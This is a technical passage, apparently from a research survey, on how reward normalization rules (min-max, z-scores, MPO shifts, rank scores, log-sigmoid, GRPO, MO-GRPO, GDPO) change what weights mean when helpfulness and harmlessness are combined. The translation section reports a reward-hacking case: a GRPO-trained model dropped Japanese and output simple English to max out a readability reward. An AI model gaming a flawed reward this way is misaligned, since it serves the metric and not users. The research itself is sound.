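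DPO fits these implicit rewards to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so their gaps are in log-odds too. If training reaches its optimum, the gap for pairs with 90% agreement is 2.20 at any $\beta$, so the log ratios must differ by $2.20/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by 81, relative to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. If the log ratio is used as a score without the factor $\beta$, the model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore gives gaps five times as large as the model trained at $\beta = 0.5$, from the same preferences.

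Some variants of DPO alter the scale further. SimPO, which Im and colleagues also study, drops the reference policy and divides a response's log-probability by its length. New weights can't reverse this division, because the divisor differs between responses of different lengths.

These scales carry over when developers mix finished policies as a weighted product, as Wang and colleagues' MPO does. Each policy already has its own reward scale and $\beta$ built in, so a reward's effective weight in the mixture is proportional to $w_i c_i/\beta_i$, as the previous section showed.

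With 90% agreement on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness, as above, an equal mixture of the two policies favors helpfulness by 2.6 to 1 if both used the same $\beta$. The ratio rises to 13 to 1 if the helpfulness policy used 0.1 and the harmlessness policy 0.5. Both Wang et al. and Shi et al. assume a common $\beta$, so only the reward scales can distort the mixture. With DPO policies, a developer never sees the rewards, but can still estimate their relative size by computing each policy's log ratio on the same set of responses and comparing how much it varies within prompts.

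### Measured scales

*Reward-Weighted Sampling* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses six public reward models to guide text generation and reports the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores on responses from the Nectar dataset. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. The table shows all six models from the first study and some from the second, with variances converted to standard deviations.

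| Reward model | Mean, Nectar | SD, Nectar | Mean, one-token replies | SD, one-token replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM 7B | 954.75 | 1,697.11 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | −4.95 | 11.18 | −18.70 | 2.39 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 3B | −2.99 | 3.84 | −6.78 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM 8B | −3.57 | 2.69 | – | – |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 0.95 | 1.32 | – | – |
| QRM-Llama3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.14 | 16.61 | 3.09 |
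| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | – | – | −30.42 | 3.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B, v0.2 | – | – | −9.27 | 1.01 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3 8B | – | – | 0.03 | under 0.032 |

On the Nectar responses, the largest standard deviation among the models' scores is about 12,000 times the smallest. All these models score general quality, so the differences cannot reflect the importance of different objectives. Some of the differences probably come from the training method. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Eurus used a modified training objective meant to help with reasoning, and that ArmoRM learned from absolute ratings and predicts 19 separate attributes. The amount of training data is a poor predictor of how much a model's scores vary. InternLM2 learned from more than 2.4 million preference pairs and the v0.2 release of the Skywork Llama model from 80,000, yet on Nectar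 the Skywork model's scores vary more than eight times as much.

The two 27-billion-parameter Skywork models make the cleanest comparison because they share a developer and a base model. They ranked fifth and third on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. The earlier release's scores have 3.4 times the standard deviation of the later one's. Judging by these replies, a developer who updated to v0.2 and kept the old weights would have cut that reward's effective weight by about 70%.

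Even the ratio between two models' scales depends on the responses. The Skywork Llama model's scores vary 2.9 times as much as GRM's on Nectar and 1.5 times as much on one-token replies, although the two studies may have used different Skywork releases. Part of the Nectar figure may also come from differences between prompts, which have no bearing on the weights. QRM's two rows of figures are harder to reconcile. One-token replies are unusual text, but they seem unlikely to raise the mean from 0.78 to 16.61, and the teams may have read different outputs of the model.

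Both studies used their reward models one at a time. Papers that add rewards together tend to publish less about their scales. *SCORE* (2025), a paper on audio generation, is an exception. It combines a measure of how well a sound matches its description, which runs from 0 to 1, with a quality score that runs from 0 to 10 and mostly falls between 5 and 7. Even after dividing the quality score by 10, the paper found large differences in mean and variance between the two.

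For language models, *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that reward models have different ranges and standardizes each reward over its dataset, but does not report the means and standard deviations. Lee and colleagues use the same harmlessness, helpfulness and humor models on the same HH-RLHF data, but train on the raw weighted sum and don't report those figures either. Yang and colleagues also convert the weights into target scores. Even after accounting for that difference, a reader would have to run the reward models to translate a weight from one paper to the other.

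Lee and colleagues discuss MO-ODPO, a method that samples two responses and trains the policy to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards. They point out that unless the rewards share a scale, the reward that varies most determines which response has the higher sum.

### Are log-odds already a common unit?

One could object that Bradley-Terry rewards need no normalization because they are already in the same unit. If each reward model accurately predicts its own raters' choices, a one-point gap means that 73% of raters would choose the higher-scoring response, whatever the objective.

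Reward gaps measured in log-odds share a unit, but that unit measures how much raters agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, while only 60% prefer a safe drug dose to a dangerous one, because few of them know the right dose. The gaps are 4.60 and 0.41, so at equal weights, fixing the typo counts for 11 times as much as fixing the dose. Both reward models could predict raters' choices perfectly, and their sum would still be an absurd measure of what matters.

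A cautious developer may reasonably want to give a reward less weight when its raters disagree, because a noisy reward is less reliable. But a user who asks for 80% harmlessness is not judging the quality of the evidence. The developer can apply such a discount openly, as a separate factor, instead of letting the raters' error rate determine it.

The unit of reward may also vary in size along the scale of a single objective. Christian and colleagues found that, when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, scores in eight of their ten models rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Differences among bad responses matter most for harmlessness, but they suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to these differences because raters are asked which response is better and never which is worse.

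Two objectives sometimes share a unit. If raters' errors are equally large on both objectives, measured by what the differences are worth, then $s$ is the same for both and log-odds gaps are directly comparable. This is a strong assumption, and agreement rates alone can't confirm it, because low agreement may come from noisy raters or from small differences. Two objectives may also be measured in the same natural unit, such as dollars or minutes of a user's time.

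The most practical case is a single choice that involves both objectives. Suppose raters choose the response they prefer overall, and an analyst predicts their choices from the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness reward between the responses. If one harmlessness point raises the log-odds of the overall choice by 0.9 and one helpfulness point raises them by 0.3, these raters trade three helpfulness points for one harmlessness point. Rescaling either reward would change its coefficient in inverse proportion, so the predictions and the underlying tradeoff would stay the same.

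## Ways to normalize rewards and what a weight means under each

Most normalization rules subtract one number from a reward and divide the result by another:

$$r_i' = \frac{r_i - a_i}{s_i}.$$

The subtracted number $a_i$ has no effect on a weighted sum, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The divisor $s_i$ sets the reward scale at $1/s_i$, so the exchange rate, in raw helpfulness points (objective 1) per raw harmlessness point (objective 2), becomes

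$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}\cdot\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

A rule of this kind effectively computes two divisors from a sample of responses. The table applies several such rules to the earlier example, in which A answers in full and scores (10, 0), B leaves out the riskiest details and scores (7, 0.7), and C refuses and scores (0, 1). At equal weights, A wins when the exchange rate is below about 4.3, B wins between about 4.3 and 23.3, and C wins above that. Response D is garbled text with a helpfulness score of −30 and a harmlessness score between 0 and 1.

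| Rule | Sample | Helpfulness divisor | Harmlessness divisor | Exchange rate | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Min-max | A, B, C | 10 | 1 | 10 | B |
| Min-max | A, B, C, D | 40 | 1 | 40 | C |
| Z-score | A, B, C | 4.19 | 0.419 | 10 | B |
| Z-score | Reference policy's responses | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | C |
| Best and worst attainable | Pareto front | 10 | 1 | 10 | B |
| Log-partition shift | Reference policy's responses | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |

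The sentence "we normalized the rewards and weighted them equally" fits every row except the first, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether the system answers in full, answers with care or refuses. The reader also needs to know which normalization rule was used and on what sample.

### Min-max scaling

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score in a sample and divides by the range, so that the sample runs from 0 to 1:

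$$r_i' = \frac{r_i - \min r_i}{\max r_i - \min r_i}.$$

Dividing each reward by its range requires only a set of scored responses. At equal weights, a gain of one percent of the helpfulness range then offsets a loss of one percent of the harmlessness range.

This method is weak because only two responses determine each range. Adding D to the sample stretches the helpfulness range from 10 to 40, so every difference in helpfulness counts for a quarter as much and the refusal wins. Adding any response with a helpfulness score below about −13.3 would also make the refusal win, even if no one would choose that response.

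The range also grows with sample size. For a normally distributed reward, it averages about 5 standard deviations in a sample of 100 responses and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000. If both rewards have distributions of the same shape, their ranges grow together and the exchange rate between them stays the same, although both rewards shrink relative to the KL penalty. If one reward has occasional extreme scores, its range grows faster, so its effective weight falls as the developer collects more data. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum mostly solves this problem. Training can also push scores above the original maximum. Letting normalized scores exceed 1 is harmless, but capping them at 1 removes any incentive to improve further.

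Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use a rule of this type in MO-ODPO before comparing the two sampled responses. In their experiments, all reward scores are "linearly scaled roughly to [0, 1]". This description doesn't specify the sample or the endpoints, and "roughly" could allow considerable deviation from that range. If the two responses are B and C and the weights are equal, B is preferred when the range is computed without D, but C is preferred when D is included. The training loss uses only this preference label, so a change of scale affects a pair only if it reverses the label, in which case the model is trained to favor the other response.

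Gupta and colleagues also use "normalizing" for the weighting step, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. This is a third meaning, distinct from the two in the first section.

Weights may have little effect even when the rewards share a common scale. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B with the same rescaling, but its fronts stayed collapsed, and changing the weights barely changed the results. The original experiments used a larger model and longer training, and produced a spread-out front. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends mainly on how easy the starting model is to steer.

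### Z-scores

A z-score subtracts the mean $\mu_i$ of a sample and divides by its standard deviation $s_i$:

$$r_i' = \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{s_i}.$$

When each reward is divided by its standard deviation, equal weights trade one standard deviation of helpfulness for one of harmlessness. Every response contributes to the standard deviation, so an outlier has less effect in a large sample. In a pool with 333 copies each of A, B and C, adding one copy of D quadruples the helpfulness range but raises the standard deviation only from 4.2 to 4.3.

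The choice of sample matters more. Over A, B and C, the standard deviations are 4.19 and 0.419, and B wins. Suppose the developer instead samples from the reference policy, whose answers vary in helpfulness but are nearly all equally safe, and gets standard deviations of 4 and 0.1. A raw harmlessness point is now worth 40 helpfulness points instead of 10, and C wins. Harmlessness gets four times the weight because the reference policy is consistent about it, not because the developer chose that weight. With the same reward models and a less consistent reference policy, the exchange rate would be different. If the sample covers many prompts, arbitrary differences between them also inflate the standard deviation, as the previous section described. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, avoid this by computing the standard deviation separately for each prompt's group of responses.

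Rewards-in-Context uses z-scores, with the mean and standard deviation of its offline training dataset. Yang and colleagues write the normalized rewards of each training response into its prompt, so that the model learns to produce responses with the scores it is given. When a user supplies weights, a formula converts them into target scores between a minimum and a maximum for each reward, so the weights never multiply the rewards. To keep a few extreme responses in the dataset from setting those limits, Yang and colleagues draw 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and use the smallest and largest, about ±4.

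They tried several conversion formulas. For a user who puts 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, limits of exactly ±4 give the following targets, in standard deviations from the dataset mean:

| Conversion | Harmlessness target | Helpfulness target |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Weights divided by the vector's length, then linear | 3.8 | −2.1 |
| Maximum for any weight of at least 1/2, linear below that | 4.0 | −0.8 |

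The paper's main experiments use the last formula. It traced nearly the same front as the second, and both did better than the linear version. But the same weights set a helpfulness target 0.8 standard deviations below average under one formula and 2.1 below under the other. The same weights can therefore set different targets in two systems that have almost the same front and the same z-scores. Under the last formula, equal weights set both targets to the maximum, and raising the harmlessness weight above one half only lowers the helpfulness target.

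### Best and worst attainable values

The rules so far measure the spread of individual responses. Another option is to measure how far the tradeoff itself extends:

$$J_i' = \frac{J_i - J_i^{\text{worst}}}{J_i^{\text{best}} - J_i^{\text{worst}}}.$$

Here $J_i^{\text{best}}$ is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach on objective $i$, and $J_i^{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest on the Pareto front. Engineers call these the utopia point and the nadir point. In the example they are (10, 1) and (0, 0), so B wins. C is more helpful than D and at least as harmless, so D is not on the front and has no effect.

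One unit is now the full range from an objective's worst value on the Pareto front to its best. This is easier to explain to a user than a standard deviation, but harder to measure, because the developer has to train a policy on each reward alone to find the best values. With two objectives, the same two runs also give the worst values, since harmlessness is lowest on the front under the most helpful policy, and vice versa. With three or more, an objective's worst value on the front may be at a point these runs don't reach.

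The result is also specific to one model and one training setup. A stronger KL penalty shrinks the attainable ranges, though not necessarily by the same factor. If every efficient policy is already quite safe, with harmlessness ranging only from 0.95 to 1, the harmlessness divisor is 0.05. If the helpfulness range is 10, equal weights then make one harmlessness point count as much as 200 helpfulness points, even though little harm is left to prevent.

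Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, use the best values without the range. Their system trains a single model for all weight vectors and offers two ways of combining objectives. One is the ordinary weighted sum. The other, called the weighted Tchebycheff function, picks the policy that maximizes

$$\min_i\; w_i\,(J_i - z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is at least as high as any attainable value of objective $i$. Every term is a shortfall from the ideal, and the function makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. Taking the ideal as (10, 1), the shortfalls are (0, 1) for A, (3, 0.3) for B and (10, 0) for C, so equal weights select A. Dividing helpfulness by 10 changes B's shortfalls to (0.3, 0.3) and C's to (1, 0), and B wins. Subtracting an ideal value therefore does not remove the dependence on scale.

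Neither of Panacea's two formulas contains a divisor, so any common scale has to come from the objectives that a developer puts into them. Those objectives can be expected rewards, the log-likelihood of good example answers, or the DPO objective, and a weight of 0.8 multiplies a different kind of quantity in each case. Panacea also has a learnable scaling factor, which is easy to mistake for reward normalization but does not change the rewards. It multiplies all the preference weights in each of the model's internal matrices by the same number, because the neighboring values there are commonly between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ and unscaled weights could be far larger than them.

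### The log-partition shift in MPO

MPO combines policies that developers have already trained on single objectives. Its normalization operator is

$$\mathcal{P}(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The subtracted term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Subtracting it leaves the first term of the DPO formula in the previous section, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the optimal policy for that reward alone to the reference policy. Training on the reward would not change the probability of a response whose normalized reward is zero, and it would multiply the probability of a response at $\beta$ by $e$, or about 2.7.

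Wang and colleagues state that the operator projects rewards onto "a shared scale". The shifted rewards below are for $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response probability one third, as in the earlier example.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.110 | −0.895 |
| B | −2.890 | −0.195 |
| C | −9.890 | 0.105 |

The helpfulness scores still span 10 points and the harmlessness scores span 1. At equal weights, A beats B by 1.15 points, as it did on the raw scores.

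The operator guarantees that each objective has a shifted score at or above zero and another at or below it. The ranges of any two objectives therefore overlap, but one can be 10 or 1,000 times as wide as the other. The proposition behind the phrase "shared scale" is that, for any two objectives, some response has a shifted score on one that lies between the lowest and highest shifted scores on the other. This is slightly too strong. In the table, none of the three helpfulness scores lies between −0.895 and 0.105, since A's is just above 0.105.

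Overlap is useful for max-min, MPO's main application. On the raw scores, max-min with the same KL penalty gives the refusal, C, about 86% of the time, because harmlessness never exceeds 1 and is usually the lower of the two rewards. After the shift, it gives A about 73% of the time and B the rest. Harmlessness no longer dominates merely because its scores are low, but helpfulness now dominates because its scores are spread out. If we first divide helpfulness by 10, max-min gives B about 79% of the time, with or without the shift. So the shift can greatly change the result of max-min, but the scale still has to be set separately.

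The authors do divide by a standard deviation elsewhere in the paper. They apply z-scores to the three public reward models in their max-min baseline, and when they compare finished policies on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, they report each reward in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean. They also mention earlier methods that subtract the lowest reward available for each prompt. This is another shift and has the same limitation.

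### Ranks within a batch

Ranking replaces each response's reward on an objective with the fraction of the other responses in its batch that it beats on that objective. Any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards, such as multiplying them all by 100, leaves these fractions unchanged. With equal weights, overtaking a tenth of the batch on helpfulness raises the combined score as much as overtaking a tenth on harmlessness.

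On helpfulness, A, B and C get 1, 0.5 and 0. On harmlessness they get 0, 0.5 and 1. Their totals are equal, so equal weights produce a three-way tie. B loses the advantage of having kept most of both qualities, because ranks do not show how much of each quality a response has. Adding a fourth response can break the tie, even if nobody would pick that response because it is worse than B on both objectives. If it scores 5 and 0.2, B gets two thirds on each objective while A and C keep the same totals as before, so B wins.

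MAESTRO uses a softened version. In a batch of $n$ responses, response $j$ gets

$$\tilde r_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \sigma\big(\tau\,(r_j - r_k)\big).$$

When $\tau$ is very large, each term is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which gives the ordinary rank. Lee and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, so the score also reflects the size of each gap and again depends partly on scale. With equal weights, the totals for A, B and C are 0.64, 0.54 and 0.33, so A wins. The raw harmlessness scores differ by at most 1, so their logistic terms stay between 0.27 and 0.73, while the larger gaps in helpfulness give terms close to 0 or 1.

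MAESTRO's batch for this step has eight prompts with one response to each, so the score compares responses to different prompts. Comparison data determine rewards only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. That constant cancels only when we compare responses to the same prompt, so it remains in MAESTRO's score.

These problems do less damage than they might because the score is not part of the policy's reward. Lee and colleagues use it only to find the weight vectors that the current policy serves worst, so that training can concentrate on them. Without a score like this, the objective with the larger rewards would dominate that search.

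Lee and colleagues also replaced the soft rank with min-max scaling and compared the resulting fronts for harmlessness against helpfulness and humor against helpfulness, averaging over five training runs. The fronts were close, and changing $\tau$ between 0.5 and 5 also made little difference. They conclude that the soft rank is not responsible for MAESTRO's results and that its advantage is convenience, since it does not require the range of each reward in advance. Both versions trained the policy on the same raw rewards, so "80% harmless" had the same exchange rate in each. The test varied only which weight vectors the policy was trained on, so it does not show that the choice of normalization hardly matters.

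### Log-sigmoid transforms

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a different group from the one behind MPO, propose a curve in place of a divisor:

$$u_i(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The reference value $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a response that is good enough on objective $i$. For a Bradley-Terry reward, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to one with the reference score, and $u_i$ is its logarithm. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies these probabilities. If raters' judgments on the different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, the unweighted sum is the log-probability that the response is good enough on all of them. A weight becomes an exponent on its objective's probability, so doubling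 the weight squares that objective's factor in the product.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use the score of a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that", as the reference value. A refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so for that objective they sample 64 responses to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and use an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. They must subtract a reference value because otherwise each prompt's arbitrary constant would determine which part of the curve applied.

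The curve is nearly straight well below the reference value and flattens out above it. Suppose one response beats the standard 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed rewards raises that relative probability by about 1%, which better reflects how little the difference matters.

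The curve can also change which response scores higher when two objectives conflict. Suppose one response beats the standard 90% of the time on both objectives, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw log-odds add up to the same total, so equal weights leave them tied. The transformed rewards favor the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

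In the paper's experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, models trained on the transformed rewards improved more on the two qualities together at every strength of the KL penalty, as judged by an evaluator model not used in training. Models trained on the raw sum usually got worse at one or the other. Because the raw sum uses untransformed rewards, some of the gain may come from a better match between the two scales rather than from the shape of the transformation.

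The reference value has much of the influence that the divisor has in other rules. In the example, we set the harmlessness standard at 1, the refusal's score, and vary only the helpfulness standard. The table shows the sum of the two transformed rewards.

| Helpfulness standard | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | **−1.36** | −1.55 | −7.69 | A |
| 0 | −1.31 | **−0.86** | −1.39 | B |
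| −5 | −1.31 | −0.85 | **−0.70** | C |

With a low standard, all three responses are helpful enough and only harmlessness separates them. With a high one, B and C pay heavily for falling short of A. The original scale also survives in part. The exchange rate at a given response is

$$\frac{w_2\,\sigma(r_2^{\text{ref}} - r_2)}{w_1\,\sigma(r_1^{\text{ref}} - r_1)},$$

and when a response is far below both standards, both logistic terms are close to 1 and the rate is simply $w_2/w_1$ in raw points. A reward model whose scores are too large because its labels were nearly unanimous therefore still has too much influence on bad responses. On the other hand, a rate that varies with the response can give safety more weight in dangerous answers than in safe ones, which constant weights on raw rewards cannot do.

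### Why a curve changes the objective

Log-sigmoid transforms and ranking change each response's score before averaging, so they can change which policies are Pareto-efficient, as squaring the scores did in the earlier example. An increasing function applied to each of a policy's expected rewards, after averaging, would leave the Pareto set unchanged because it preserves every dominance comparison.

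We can add a response E to the example, with 8.5 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. On the raw scores, a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has expected rewards of (8.5, 0.35). It matches E on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness, so always giving E is not Pareto-efficient. The log-sigmoid transform, with standards of 0 and 1, changes this. A, B and E are all far above the helpfulness standard, so their transformed helpfulness scores are close to zero, but E's score of −0.0002 is still higher than the mixture's average of −0.0005. No mixture of A, B and C dominates E any more, so always giving E joins the Pareto set.

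The difference in helpfulness is tiny, and a developer might reasonably ignore it. But converting the weights and $\beta$, which corrects for a difference in divisors, does not correct for a curve. If one of two systems passes its rewards through a curve, there may be no weight vector on the raw rewards that selects the same policy.

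## How normalization during reinforcement learning changes the weights in effect

The normalization rules in the previous section use divisors computed once from a fixed sample. Many developers instead normalize rewards during reinforcement learning, computing new divisors for every prompt at every training step. The same weight can then represent a different exchange rate on each prompt, and the rate can change as the model learns.

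### How GRPO combines rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the current policy, often between 4 and 16. With several objectives, developers usually score every response on each one and add the weighted scores, which gives response $j$ a total of $R_j = \sum_i w_i r_{ij}$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals:

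$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

The result, $A_j$, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage produces a larger change.

Writing out the total shows what the division does to the weights:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij} - \bar r_i).$$

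Here $\bar r_i$ is the group's mean on objective $i$ and $S$ is the standard deviation of the totals. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, $S$ is a single factor that the whole group shares. Dividing by it sets the overall size of the advantages but doesn't change the ratio between the rewards.

Suppose a group consists of responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with raw scores of (10, 0), (7, 0.7) and (0, 1) and equal weights. Their advantages are 0.99, 0.38 and −1.37, so training favors A, the response that answers in full. If we multiply harmlessness by 100, the advantages become −1.37, 0.38 and 0.99, and training favors C, the refusal. Normalizing the total gives both sets of advantages a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it does not remove the dependence on scale.

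### Variance as a hidden weight

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. Their first theorem covers an unweighted sum of rewards and a very large group:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ within the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. In that case, a reward that varies five times as much has the same influence as one with five times the weight.

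They simulate two independent rewards with equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, so the two rewards' correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these gives each reward's share of the variance in the advantage, about 4% and 96%.

When objectives conflict, training may even lower a reward that has a positive weight. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the theorem implies that the smaller one's correlation with the advantage is −0.33. Responses that do well on the smaller reward therefore tend to have low advantages, so training will probably push it down.

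MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_i \frac{r_{ij} - \bar r_i}{s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the group's standard deviation on objective $i$. Both correlations in the simulated case are now $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. In the conflicting case, both are 0.5. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies $s_i$ by the same constant, so the reward scale cancels. Responses A, B and C get −0.32, 0.64 and −0.32 whether or not we multiply harmlessness by 100, and training favors B.

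Multiplying each standardized reward by a weight gives the weights a definition that does not depend on the reward model's units. The weights mean the same thing as they do with the z-scores in the previous section, except that the standard deviations come from the current policy's responses to one prompt. Ichihara and colleagues test only equal weights and leave other weightings to future work.

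### Translations that stopped being Japanese

Their main experiment trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimates a translation's accuracy, and the other, jReadability, estimates how easy the Japanese is to read. Readability scores varied more within groups than BLEURT scores did. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's.

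| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in both models. Both changes were largest in Llama because it stopped writing in Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, it returned a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 on readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

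A Japanese readability measure that gives English text a near-perfect score is a bad reward at any weight. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language to the Chinese readability reward cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. So the unequal variances mattered mainly because they gave a flawed reward most of the influence.

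The win rates also need some caution. A third model, Qwen, had almost the same accuracy and readability scores after MO-GRPO as before, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time, so the judge was responding to something these two scores did not measure.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated in advance from an older translation dataset. This also prevented the failure, but the results were slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that using a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. The fixed version needs an extra pass over the data, and the standard deviations differ between kinds of text, but it keeps the exchange rate between rewards constant.

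### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at NVIDIA and unrelated to *Preference Orchestrator*, starts from a different criticism of GRPO, that it gives the same advantages to groups with different rewards. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, also standardizes each reward within the group. It then multiplies each standardized reward by its weight, adds the results, and rescales the sums over the whole training batch.

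In the GDPO paper's example, each group has two responses, scored 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in the other. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the better response satisfied only one objective in the first group and both in the second. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. Both methods give the better response the higher advantage, so in this example they differ only in how strongly each group affects training.

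The paper also describes three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero, and Liu and colleagues say that GDPO's would not be. Each standardized reward is non-zero, but at equal weights each response's two rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO's advantages are also zero.

In the tool-calling experiment, models learn to call software functions in a required format. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five runs was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. With 3 billion parameters, the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

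Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a variant known as Dr. GRPO. It reached 29.3% accuracy but produced no correctly formatted outputs. One possible reason is that the correctness reward can vary six times as much as the format reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can scale differences in format up to a full-strength signal on prompts where every response is equally correct, whereas Dr. GRPO leaves those differences small on every prompt.

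The mathematics experiment rewards a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and the share of overlong answers was 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.1% accuracy with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, with 0.2% and 2.1% of answers overlong. On two of the other four benchmarks, the larger model was slightly more accurate with GRPO.

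### An exchange rate for every prompt

The definition that MO-GRPO and GDPO give to a weight has a cost. Leaving aside GDPO's rescaling over the batch, the advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i(x,t)}\,(r_{ij} - \bar r_i),$$

where $s_i(x,t)$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ among the responses to prompt $x$ at training step $t$. By the effective-weight rule, the weight on the raw reward is $w_i/s_i(x,t)$, so each prompt has its own exchange rate.

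Suppose one prompt asks about drug doses and another asks for a soup recipe. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 4 on both. Harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the drug question but only 0.01 on the recipe, because every recipe is safe. If each reward is divided by its standard deviation on that prompt, equal weights make a harmlessness point worth 10 helpfulness points on the drug question and 400 on the recipe. On the raw scale, this puts 91% of the weight on harmlessness for the drug question and 99.8% for the recipe, so the training signal is more sensitive to harm on the recipe, where there is less harm to prevent.

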